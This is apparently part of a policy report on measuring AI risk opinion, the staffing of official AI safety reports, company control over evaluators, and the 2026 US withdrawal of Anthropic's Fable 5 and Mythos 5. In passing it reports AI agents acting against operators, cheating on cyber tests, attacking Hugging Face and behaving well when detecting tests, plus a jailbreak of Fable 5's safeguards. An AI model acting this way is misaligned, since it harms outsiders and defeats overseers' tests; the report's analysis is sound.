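The best-known figure for agreement among climate scientists is 97%. It comes from *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, by John Cook and colleagues (2013), who read the abstracts of 11,944 papers published from 1991 to 2011. Of those abstracts, 32.6% endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% were uncertain about the cause, and 66.4% took no position. The 97% is the share that endorsed the view when the abstracts that took no position are excluded.

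Mark Lynas and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise with newer papers in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change in the peer-reviewed scientific literature*. They drew 3,000 papers at random from 88,125 published since 2012 and excluded 282 that were not about the climate. Of the remaining 2,718 papers, 892 endorsed human causation, 4 rejected it and 1,822 took no position.

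The two headline figures use different methods, because Lynas and colleagues counted the neutral papers as part of the consensus. Both datasets allow both calculations:

| Method | Papers from 1991–2011 | Papers since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out papers with no position | 97.1% | 99.6% |
| Count every paper that doesn't reject human causation or express uncertainty about it | 99.0% | 99.9% |

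Agreement rose by either method, but by less than comparing 97% with "greater than 99%" might suggest. The large number of neutral papers isn't a sign of doubt, since a paper on coral reefs, for example, has little reason to restate the cause of global warming.

### Measuring opinion about extreme AI risks

Researchers can't measure consensus on AI risk by sorting abstracts, as they have for climate change, because few papers take a position on whether people will lose control of AI. Bengio and colleagues cited six works on one side of that question and four on the other. Those counts show only what they chose to cite, so they don't amount to a 60% consensus.

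Researchers have asked experts for probabilities instead. These are some of the main results:

| Source | Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 1,321 authors of AI papers | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Specialists in AI risk | Catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2030 | Mean of about 17%, or 9% with cost-effective precautions |
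| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | Median 62% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the 2023 figures for one of several versions of the question. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, across the versions, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

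Only 15% of the people invited took that survey, so the results may overrepresent worried researchers. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies that the invitation didn't mention risk. The median was also 5% among people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but if people who had hardly considered the question gave the same median answer as everyone else, the estimate may owe little to expertise.

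*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds, between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. For 18 of the risks, they estimated a more than 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no further precautions.

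That result is less alarming than it sounds, because "catastrophe" included a financial loss of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also warned that experts who volunteer for such studies may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than *superforecasters* (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) do. Even after three rounds, the experts disagreed most about the likelihood of the very worst outcomes.

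The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used a much higher threshold for catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people. The median expert forecast for that outcome by 2030 was 0.08% if AI progress was slow and 1% if it was rapid. These figures don't contradict the Delphi study, since a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but not in this one.

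Who answers a survey affects the result even when the wording is nearly the same. Before a public event at Harvard on AI's existential risk, audience members answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey, and their median answer fell between 40% and 60%. Individual experts also attach different time frames and conditions to their estimates, so averaging them would be meaningless. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists several estimates from that autumn. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

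### Why 97% and 5% are not comparable

A share of papers measures how many authors accept a statement, whereas a median probability measures how likely the middle expert thinks an event is and does not by itself show how much the experts agree. If 100 experts all put the chance of a disaster at 5%, the median is 5%. If 49 say 0%, two say 5% and 49 say 90%, the median is still 5%, but the experts are sharply divided and the mean is 44%.

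The researchers surveyed in 2023 were somewhere in between, since their mean was about three times their median. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) measured the split more directly for a broader set of AI forecasts. About half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a great deal of uncertainty would remain even if the experts all agreed.

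The surveys also cover different kinds of claim. Cook and colleagues measured agreement about the cause of warming that has already happened, while the AI surveys ask about a future event with no precedent. "Humans are causing global warming" is more comparable to "AI models can find security flaws in software", which hardly any expert would now dispute. A fairer comparison for AI extinction would be the chance that climate change kills a tenth of humanity, which the 97% figure does not measure. Comparing 97% with 5% therefore gives the impression that AI researchers disagree about everything, when they disagree mainly about what will happen in the future.

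### Loss of control on the IPCC's scale

The claim that people *could* lose control of advanced AI is too weak for the IPCC's confidence ratings to be of much use. Almost anything could happen, so an author might give the claim high confidence without telling a minister anything. A more useful claim is that, without better safeguards, people *will* lose control of an advanced AI system this century and find control extremely costly or impossible to regain. This keeps the strict meaning that Bengio and colleagues gave to "loss of control".

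The evidence for this version was limited at the start of 2026 because most of it came from theory and laboratory experiments. It became stronger that summer, after incidents in which agents acted against their operators' wishes outside a laboratory. But staff soon stopped the agents in UK AISI's test, so that incident is weak evidence that people could not regain control. A generous assessor might now call the evidence medium. Agreement is low because some experts consider the scenario implausible.

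With medium evidence and low agreement, an assessor would rate the claim *low confidence*, or *very low confidence* if they thought the summer's incidents had little bearing on permanent loss of control.

A low-confidence label means that the evidence is limited and experts disagree, but it is easy to misread as meaning that the claim is probably false. The opposite claim, that people will keep control of advanced AI throughout the century, would also get low confidence for the same reasons. A minister who saw only one of the two labels could underestimate or overestimate the risk, depending on which one it was.

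Splitting the claim into parts gives more informative results. These labels are one reasonable reading of the evidence, not anybody's official rating:

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents have taken harmful actions on real systems that their operators did not intend | Robust | High | Very high |
| Frontier models have some of the abilities they would need to undermine human control | Robust | Medium | High |
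| Current training methods tend to produce models that would use those abilities against their operators | Medium | Low | Low |
| Without better safeguards, people will permanently lose control of an advanced AI system this century | Limited to medium | Low | Very low to low |

The ratings used in climate assessment don't suit some claims about AI risk, partly because the evidence comes from existing AI models and the claims are about models that nobody has built. Climate scientists extrapolate too, but the physical laws in their models will still hold in 2100. "Limited evidence" normally means that researchers have found little, but in AI it may mean that a company hasn't published what it found, or that a model behaved well because it detected a test.

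A 5% probability falls within "very unlikely" on the IPCC's likelihood scale, but the IPCC normally reserves such terms for findings in which it already has high confidence. Applying the term to a survey median would make a guess look like a measurement.

AI risk assessment would do better to borrow the emissions scenario. The IPCC estimates how much warming would follow from each of several emissions paths, without predicting which one people will take. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar when it asked for separate risk estimates under slow and rapid AI progress. The answers were 2% and 10% by 2100, which shows that much of the risk depends on how capable AI becomes. The comparison has limits, since climate scientists put their scenarios into a tested physical model, while the forecasters had only their own judgement.

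### Should governments approve AI findings?

Supporters of IPCC-style approval for AI mainly want governments to act on the findings. Geden (2025) describes a core function of the IPCC as creating a "scientifically authoritative but politically legitimized consensus". Pouget and colleagues add that agreeing on a text is useful in itself, because the officials involved often meet again in other negotiations. If the American and Chinese governments had both approved the sentence "AI agents have broken into real companies", neither could easily dismiss the problem later.

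But governments can only approve a text if they take part in the process. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, voted against appointing the members of the UN panel and has withdrawn from the IPCC. If every other government approved a text, it would still be useful to them, but it would lack the agreement of the United States, which matters most.

Government approval would slow AI assessment less than opponents suggest, because the approval session takes only a week or two of the IPCC's long cycle. Governments also approve summaries for IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, and Oweke puts IPBES's cycle at three years. They could approve a two-page statement about AI every year, which would take about half a day at the IPCC's pace of about 30 pages a week.

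The much stronger reason to avoid government approval is political. IPCC authors can refuse a government's wording because they have chapters of evidence to support their own. Authors with limited evidence would find it much harder to do so, and governments would therefore have the most influence over the claims that are hardest to check. Pouget and colleagues saw this danger in estimates of how likely future scenarios are. *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects the model altogether and calls the IPCC's assessments "supposedly authoritative". That description goes too far, since the IPCC's main finding about warming has held up for decades.

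The UN's committee on atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, uses a compromise in which governments supply data and comment on drafts but don't approve them, and the General Assembly acknowledges the finished reports in a resolution. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this arrangement would work for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions. Such a resolution would also leave governments free to ignore any particular finding.

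Others object to seeking consensus while the field is so young, because an agreed text can hide disagreement. The Irish nominee to the 2024 interim report, for example, recorded a concern that its general tone was "excessively negative", which a smoother text would have concealed. The objection is convincing for forecasts of extreme outcomes but not for measurements, because experts can agree on whether a model completed a test.

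A government or company that wants to delay can point to any published disagreement as a reason to wait. Vague phrases such as "some experts" make this easier, because a lobbyist can imply that "some" means "most". Reporting how many experts hold each view would make that harder.

The most sensible arrangement is probably for governments to help choose the questions, perhaps approve a short list of well-measured findings, and leave the forecasts to scientists, who could publish the spread of their estimates with a date and a definition attached. The UN panel's 40 members could answer one such question anonymously in an afternoon, which would show whether the panel's "broad consensus" on loss of control means nearly all of them or a slim majority.

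## Who supplies the experts and the evidence

None of the 34 people who led or wrote the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* listed an AI company as an employer, but companies supplied much of the evidence. For example, the report relied on developers' own security analyses to describe how criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. Critics complain that official bodies take too many experts from a small community that was already worried about catastrophe, and that these bodies can learn only what companies choose to show them.

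### The writers and advisers, by employer

The table groups contributors by the first affiliation the 2026 edition lists for each. "University or research institute" includes public institutes such as Inria in France. An "AI safety organisation" is a group outside the universities that works mainly on the risks or governance of advanced AI. "Other" covers think tanks with a broader focus, public agencies, professional bodies and two people who called themselves independent.

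| Group | University or research institute | AI safety organisation | AI company | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair and writers | 19 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 34 |
| Senior advisers | 20 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| Both groups | 39 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 58 |

Safety organisations therefore employed 29% of the writers and none of the senior advisers. Some of these classifications are debatable. Epoch AI mostly measures trends in the technology, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience also works on other dangers. Moving both to "other" would cut the number of writers from safety organisations from ten to eight. Counting Bengio under LawZero, his safety non-profit, would add one.

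An expert's employer is a crude guide to their opinions. A university researcher may depend on grants from the philanthropies that fund the safety groups, and someone at a safety group may think catastrophe is unlikely.

The table leaves out the Expert Advisory Panel because the 2026 edition names only the countries and organisations that nominated its members. The July 2025 membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* names 31 people. Six worked at universities or research centres, two at companies (Sony and LobsterTel) and none at an AI safety organisation. Most of the rest worked for governments or international bodies.

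Five of the roughly 30 civil society organisations that reviewed the draft also employed one of its writers: the Alan Turing Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and SaferAI. Carnegie also employed a senior adviser, and its president reviewed the text informally. People do criticise their colleagues' work, but they are less likely to question an assumption that their whole organisation shares.

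### People and money that move between the groups

The roughly 100 staff of UK AISI came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The careers of a few well-known people show some of the routes:

- **From companies to an institute.** Geoffrey Irving led a team at OpenAI and another at DeepMind before joining UK AISI, where he became chief scientist. Irving, in *Why I joined AISI*, urged other technical people to follow.
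- **From an institute to a company's board.** Paul Christiano, who worked at the US centre, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI.
- **From intelligence to an institute.** Adam Beaumont was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, before he became UK AISI's interim director, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported.
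- **From philanthropy to a company or think tank.** The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, for Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who helped build Open Philanthropy, moved to Carnegie and disclosed in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* a marriage to the president of a major AI company.

These cases show that a tester's next employer may be a company whose models the tester has examined, a familiar worry about regulators in any industry. They don't show how many people take each route.

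Money moves between the groups as well. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that government funding for the field overtook philanthropy around 2023, after years in which the field depended on one donor. Some of that money reaches safety groups such as the testing non-profit METR, which lists UK AISI among its funders. This complicates UK AISI's plan to have METR review the July 2026 incident, because METR would be examining one of its own funders.

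### The charge that one community set the questions

Ahmed and colleagues' ethnography found that AI safety is a close-knit field with a risk of monoculture. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they argue that the field grew as people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (which gives great weight to future generations) and existential risk merged into one community. Its members share moral convictions and methods for producing knowledge. The community recruits newcomers through online forums and career advice, and turns its concerns into findings through forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they help shape how outsiders think about AI.

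*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed a network of more than 6,000 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies harms such as discrimination. It found that each field connects mostly with itself and that the links between the two are fragile. A government that recruits through one field's network may therefore hear little from the other field.

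The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson raised the problem in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), published before the Bletchley summit. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a *sociotechnical* approach, which studies a model together with the people and institutions around it, could limit AI's dangers. If a hospital used a model to rank patients for treatment, a technical test would check whether the model followed its instructions, while a sociotechnical study would also examine who wrote the instructions, whether nurses could overrule the ranking, and which patients waited longer because of it. Lazar and Nelson also pointed out that companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products.

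Some critics think the word "safety" narrows the debate. In a speech at the time of the summit, Vice President Harris promised to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, objected that her speech still tied policymaking to the idea of "safe AI". Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, noted that the White House had used "safety" more broadly in 2022, when its principle of safe systems covered discrimination and limits on the use of data.

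Others think a broader definition would be harmful. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, the investor Mike Solana said that grouping existential risk with the question of who appears in AI-generated pictures was a "purposeful confusion of terms".

The charge is more convincing about the choice of questions than about the answers. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias and privacy, and one of the two people who advised Bengio during its planning came from a safety organisation, the KIRA Center. But the contributor list doesn't show who proposed the narrower scope. Ministers had their own reasons to focus on cyberattacks and bioweapons, which security agencies already worried about. The British government removed bias from its institute's mandate while also moving away from the word "safety", so the safety community can't have been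 the only influence.

### What defenders reply

Several prominent critics took part in the 2026 edition. Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser and Sayash Kapoor was a writer. Both are Princeton computer scientists who have long argued that people exaggerate what AI can do. Other senior advisers included Nelson and Daron Acemoglu, an economist who expects modest economic gains from AI.

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also describes a field that has broadened in response to its critics. It cites Shalaleh Rismani, a core writer of the 2026 edition, for work that treats AI safety as a property of whole systems. Another writer, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, has studied how the two camps deal with each other, from "radical confrontation" to "critical bridging".

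This is a good reply to the claim that the organisers excluded dissenters. It is weaker evidence that the dissenters agreed with the result, given the disclaimer that the text need not represent any contributor's views. A critic invited to improve a chapter on loss of control can make it more accurate, but can't easily replace it with a chapter on discrimination.

Defenders also argue that expertise is scarce. Testing whether an AI agent can take over a network requires knowing how to get the best performance out of the agent, and few people learned this outside AI companies and safety groups. Scarcity explains much of the recruitment for technical tests, but it is a poor explanation for a lack of people who understand hospitals, labour markets or elections, since universities have plenty of them.

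The best reply is that some of the community's predictions came true. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set much of the field's agenda, named five problems. One was *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well without doing the intended task. Ten years later, UK AISI reported that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber tests. Another was harmful side effects. In July 2026, agents trying to pass a test acted against outsiders unconnected to it.

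These successes deserve weight because the researchers described the problems before such capable models existed. A fair assessment would also count failed predictions and the ethics researchers' successes in predicting discrimination and misuse. It would treat "agents will break rules" and "people will permanently lose control" as separate predictions, because being right about the first only partly supports the second.

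### Poorer countries and other languages

Only five of the 58 writers and advisers had a first-listed employer outside Europe and North America. Two were at Tsinghua University and one at Concordia AI, both in Beijing, and the other two were at universities in Brazil and Chile.

The advisory panel is more varied. The World Bank classes 11 of the 29 countries that nominated members (38%) as low- or middle-income, while more than four-fifths of the world's people live in such countries. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are the only African countries among the 29, and Rwanda is the only low-income one. The UN panel's members come from a wider range of countries.

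Australia, with about 27 million people, supplied four of the organisations that reviewed the 2026 draft. Africa, with about 1.5 billion, supplied about five, including Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan language technology company.

Evidence from poorer countries is also thin because fewer people there use AI. Bengio and colleagues estimate that adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Researchers who look for harm among existing users there will find less of it, but their findings will be a poor guide to what happens when adoption grows.

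The network of institutes has tested safeguards in ten languages, and only one of them, Kiswahili, is native to Africa. The tests did not cover Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Bengali or Portuguese, which are among the world's most widely spoken languages. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in languages other than English, so assessors who rely on English tests will probably overestimate how well the safeguards protect most of the world's people.

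### What companies control

A company can influence an official finding without employing any of the experts, by deciding which version of a model testers get, how long they have, which internal records they see and what they may publish. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that information about AI's risks has come mainly from the companies.

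Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that when UK AISI began to study defences for containing a model that might misbehave, no developer had any in place, so the researchers had to simulate the defences and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring systems. An outside researcher can now study a real defence, but only if the company that runs it agrees.

METR publishes more about its terms than the government institutes do, so its work gives the clearest view of what such agreements can contain:

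| METR's work | What the company provided | What the company could block |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February–March 2026 | Their most capable internal models, with the models' raw written reasoning | METR noted any important redactions in the text |
| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment, published in October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | The whole review or any part of it |
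| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, published in November | Internal data and staff interviews over about 11 weeks | Any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had happened |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. A veto matters even when the company doesn't use it, because readers never see the reviews that a company blocks, and a reviewer may soften a sentence in advance.

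The terms then improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. But evaluators' access doesn't guarantee that the public can see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible, since the subject was how quickly the company improves its models, but it means readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

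Outside investigators can also get access in stages. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises. The first dataset had limitations, so OpenAI invited the investigators back twice for more data and experiments. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, but a body with legal powers would not have needed an invitation.

Governments can also interrupt access to models, as the White House reportedly did to UK AISI in September 2026. A British law requiring companies to share models would strengthen the institute's position, but American developers might then face contradictory demands from the two governments.

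### Outside evaluators as a check

Evaluators who depend on a company's cooperation can still criticise it in public. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few participants, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

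In November, METR again agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models had been low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These reviews are useful because they assess the conclusion and the quality of the argument for it separately. A reader who knew only that METR agreed the risk was low would miss most of the criticism.

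Anthropic widened METR's access five months after the critical review in May, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship. This evidence is encouraging but limited. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and a company in that position may benefit from a critic whom investors trust. A smaller, lesser-known evaluator might not get the same treatment.

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's coding tool. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't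 depend financially on the company they evaluate. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, but said neither existed yet.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that evaluators, whatever their funding, should publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions. Otherwise, a company could hire a friendly evaluator and few people would notice. Cotra admits that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack fell short of this ideal, because METR described its methods but didn't publish its prompts or code.

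Government institutes could immediately copy METR's practice of attaching a redaction statement to each result. UK AISI could then tell readers when it had left out evidence important to a particular conclusion, which would be more informative than its general notice about withheld material and would not reveal any secrets.

METR can't replace a regulator, because it can publish criticism of a company but can't make the company respond. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it hadn't meant to claim that it had audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight.

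Some people in the safety community think the companies' influence extends beyond access. A critic responding to Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* wrote that companies had "heavily captured" AI safety, and that ties to OpenAI had led researchers, the critic included, to behave with less integrity. If that's right, governments that hire from the safety community may adopt the companies' assumptions as well as the community's worries about catastrophe.

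### How to recognise a biased selection

A high level of worry among specialists could mean that worried people enter the field, or that studying the evidence makes people worried. Suppose 20% of AI researchers in general are seriously worried about catastrophe, compared with 100 of the 140 who specialise in the subject (71%). Both explanations can produce that figure:

| | Worried people enter the field | The field makes people worried |
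|---|---|---|
| Worried before specialising | 100 of 140 | 28 of 140 |
| Worried afterwards | 100 of 140 | 100 of 140 |

Researchers can't distinguish these by surveying current specialists, but they could by surveying people before they enter the field and again two years later. If most had changed their minds, researchers would then need to find out whether evidence or social pressure had persuaded them. They could give the same evidence to security engineers who work alone, with no forum or employer to please, and see whether their views changed as much.

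Several of the 2026 edition's statements about AI agents proved too cautious within months. If alarmists had dominated the writing, one would expect the report to exaggerate what AI could do. These errors therefore count against the charge of exaggeration, at least for current abilities, though they don't test anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

None of these methods can determine whether loss of control deserves more attention than discrimination, because people who agree on the probabilities may still care about different harms. For the factual claims, a government could pay two teams to write the same chapter from the same evidence, one recruited mainly from safety organisations and the other from universities and AI ethics groups. If the chapters reached similar conclusions, the writers' employers would matter much less than the critics fear.

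## How official findings lead to laws, restrictions and purchases

On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had ninety minutes to comply and couldn't check its users' nationalities in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. No official testing body had published a finding against either model.

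Test results have an effect only if a ministry, a regulator, a buyer or the developer acts on them. Officials can also act without test results.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners with weaker ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

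Lutnick's letter gave a different reason. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic didn't comply. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes a third reason, which an unnamed official gave Axios: the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems. These reasons require different remedies. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak with a better filter, but it couldn't control how quickly the government secured its networks.

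The government published neither the letter nor the evidence, and no public body had stated the claim it acted on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department normally keeps such "is informed" letters private and has often used them to restrict exports of chip technology to China. Officials told Anthropic little more than they told the public. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter lacked specific details and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally.

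The claim may also have been weak. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If that's right, removing Fable 5 denied attackers very little. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and it tested only what the Amazon researchers had reported, not what a foreign intelligence service might achieve with more time. The government may also have had secret evidence.

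A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, a private company's report outweighed the government's own testing within three days.

Anthropic's main recourse was to negotiate, and its technical staff met officials almost daily. The legal basis for the order looked open to challenge. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that under three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote access to software did not count as an export. An essay in the Harvard Law Review adds that the rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from specified countries, while his order covered all foreign nationals.

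No court ruled on these points. Legion LegalTech, a small company that used Fable 5 to build software for lawyers, sued on 23 June. Its founder later testified in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026) that the order had no expiry date and gave customers no way to apply for access. The government withdrew the order a week after the suit, and Legion dropped the case.

Members of Congress could question the order but not reverse it. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether other models had the same capability and what would persuade the department to restore access.

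The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, with staff and computing power to help test them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day.

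By then the US centre had tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The centre's own account would be better evidence, because Anthropic's summary leaves out the scores and any reservations. If the summary is accurate, the original order is harder to justify, since the old safeguards were the ones in place on 12 June.

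### A voluntary framework with secret rules

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on early government access to advanced models. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the process works as follows:

1. Government agencies develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
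3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose which partners get early access.

An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*. The signed order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer would need another legal basis to challenge the NSA's decision. Such a challenge would be difficult anyway, because the tests are classified and agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate".

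Critics think the process became compulsory in practice. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system and asks which models it covers, who can see its rules, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for UK AISI, which temporarily lost access to new American models in September.

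After the action against Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of partners. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Conner argues that such steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion.

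A company might obey a voluntary request because refusing could cost it more. Suppose waiting 30 days would cost a developer $100 million and a forced withdrawal after release would cost it $1 billion. If waiting removes the risk of withdrawal, refusing makes financial sense only if the developer thinks the chance of withdrawal is below 10%. After June, it would need a lot of confidence to believe the chance was that low.

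The requests may still have been sensible. OpenAI described its limited launch as a short-term step while the government designed a repeatable process, and many safety researchers had long wanted governments to examine dangerous models before release. Conner accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos too. But outsiders can't tell whether officials apply the same standard to every company, because the framework is secret.

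Axios reported in August 2026 that only participating companies would see the details of the White House's AI framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules", according to Fortune (2026).

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it on 1 September, as Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the official reply of 30 October. The government had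 found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page:

| Records | Pages | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | The framework, dated 31 July |
| 1 | 7 | A draft executive order from May, which the government cited as the record on its legal authority |
| 28 | 46 | Messages to AI companies about which partners could have early access |

The government argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security. This is plausible for any description of the tests, and for a list of partners, from which attackers could learn which organisations hold the most powerful models. The argument is less convincing for basic procedure, such as how long a review lasts and how a company can object. The government said it couldn't separate out anything suitable for release.

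The secrecy makes planning harder. Rothrock testified that Legion had to consider moving some of its few engineers onto backup systems without knowing whether another sudden suspension was likely. In the declaration, Rothrock objected to reviewing powerful models under rules that customers can't read, but not to reviewing them in general.

### Alerts under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets out how a scientific warning can lead to a penalty. The European Commission selects a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI providers. The panel can send a *qualified alert* to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. To do so, the panel needs "reason to suspect" that a model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The alert must state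 the facts and the panel's reasons.

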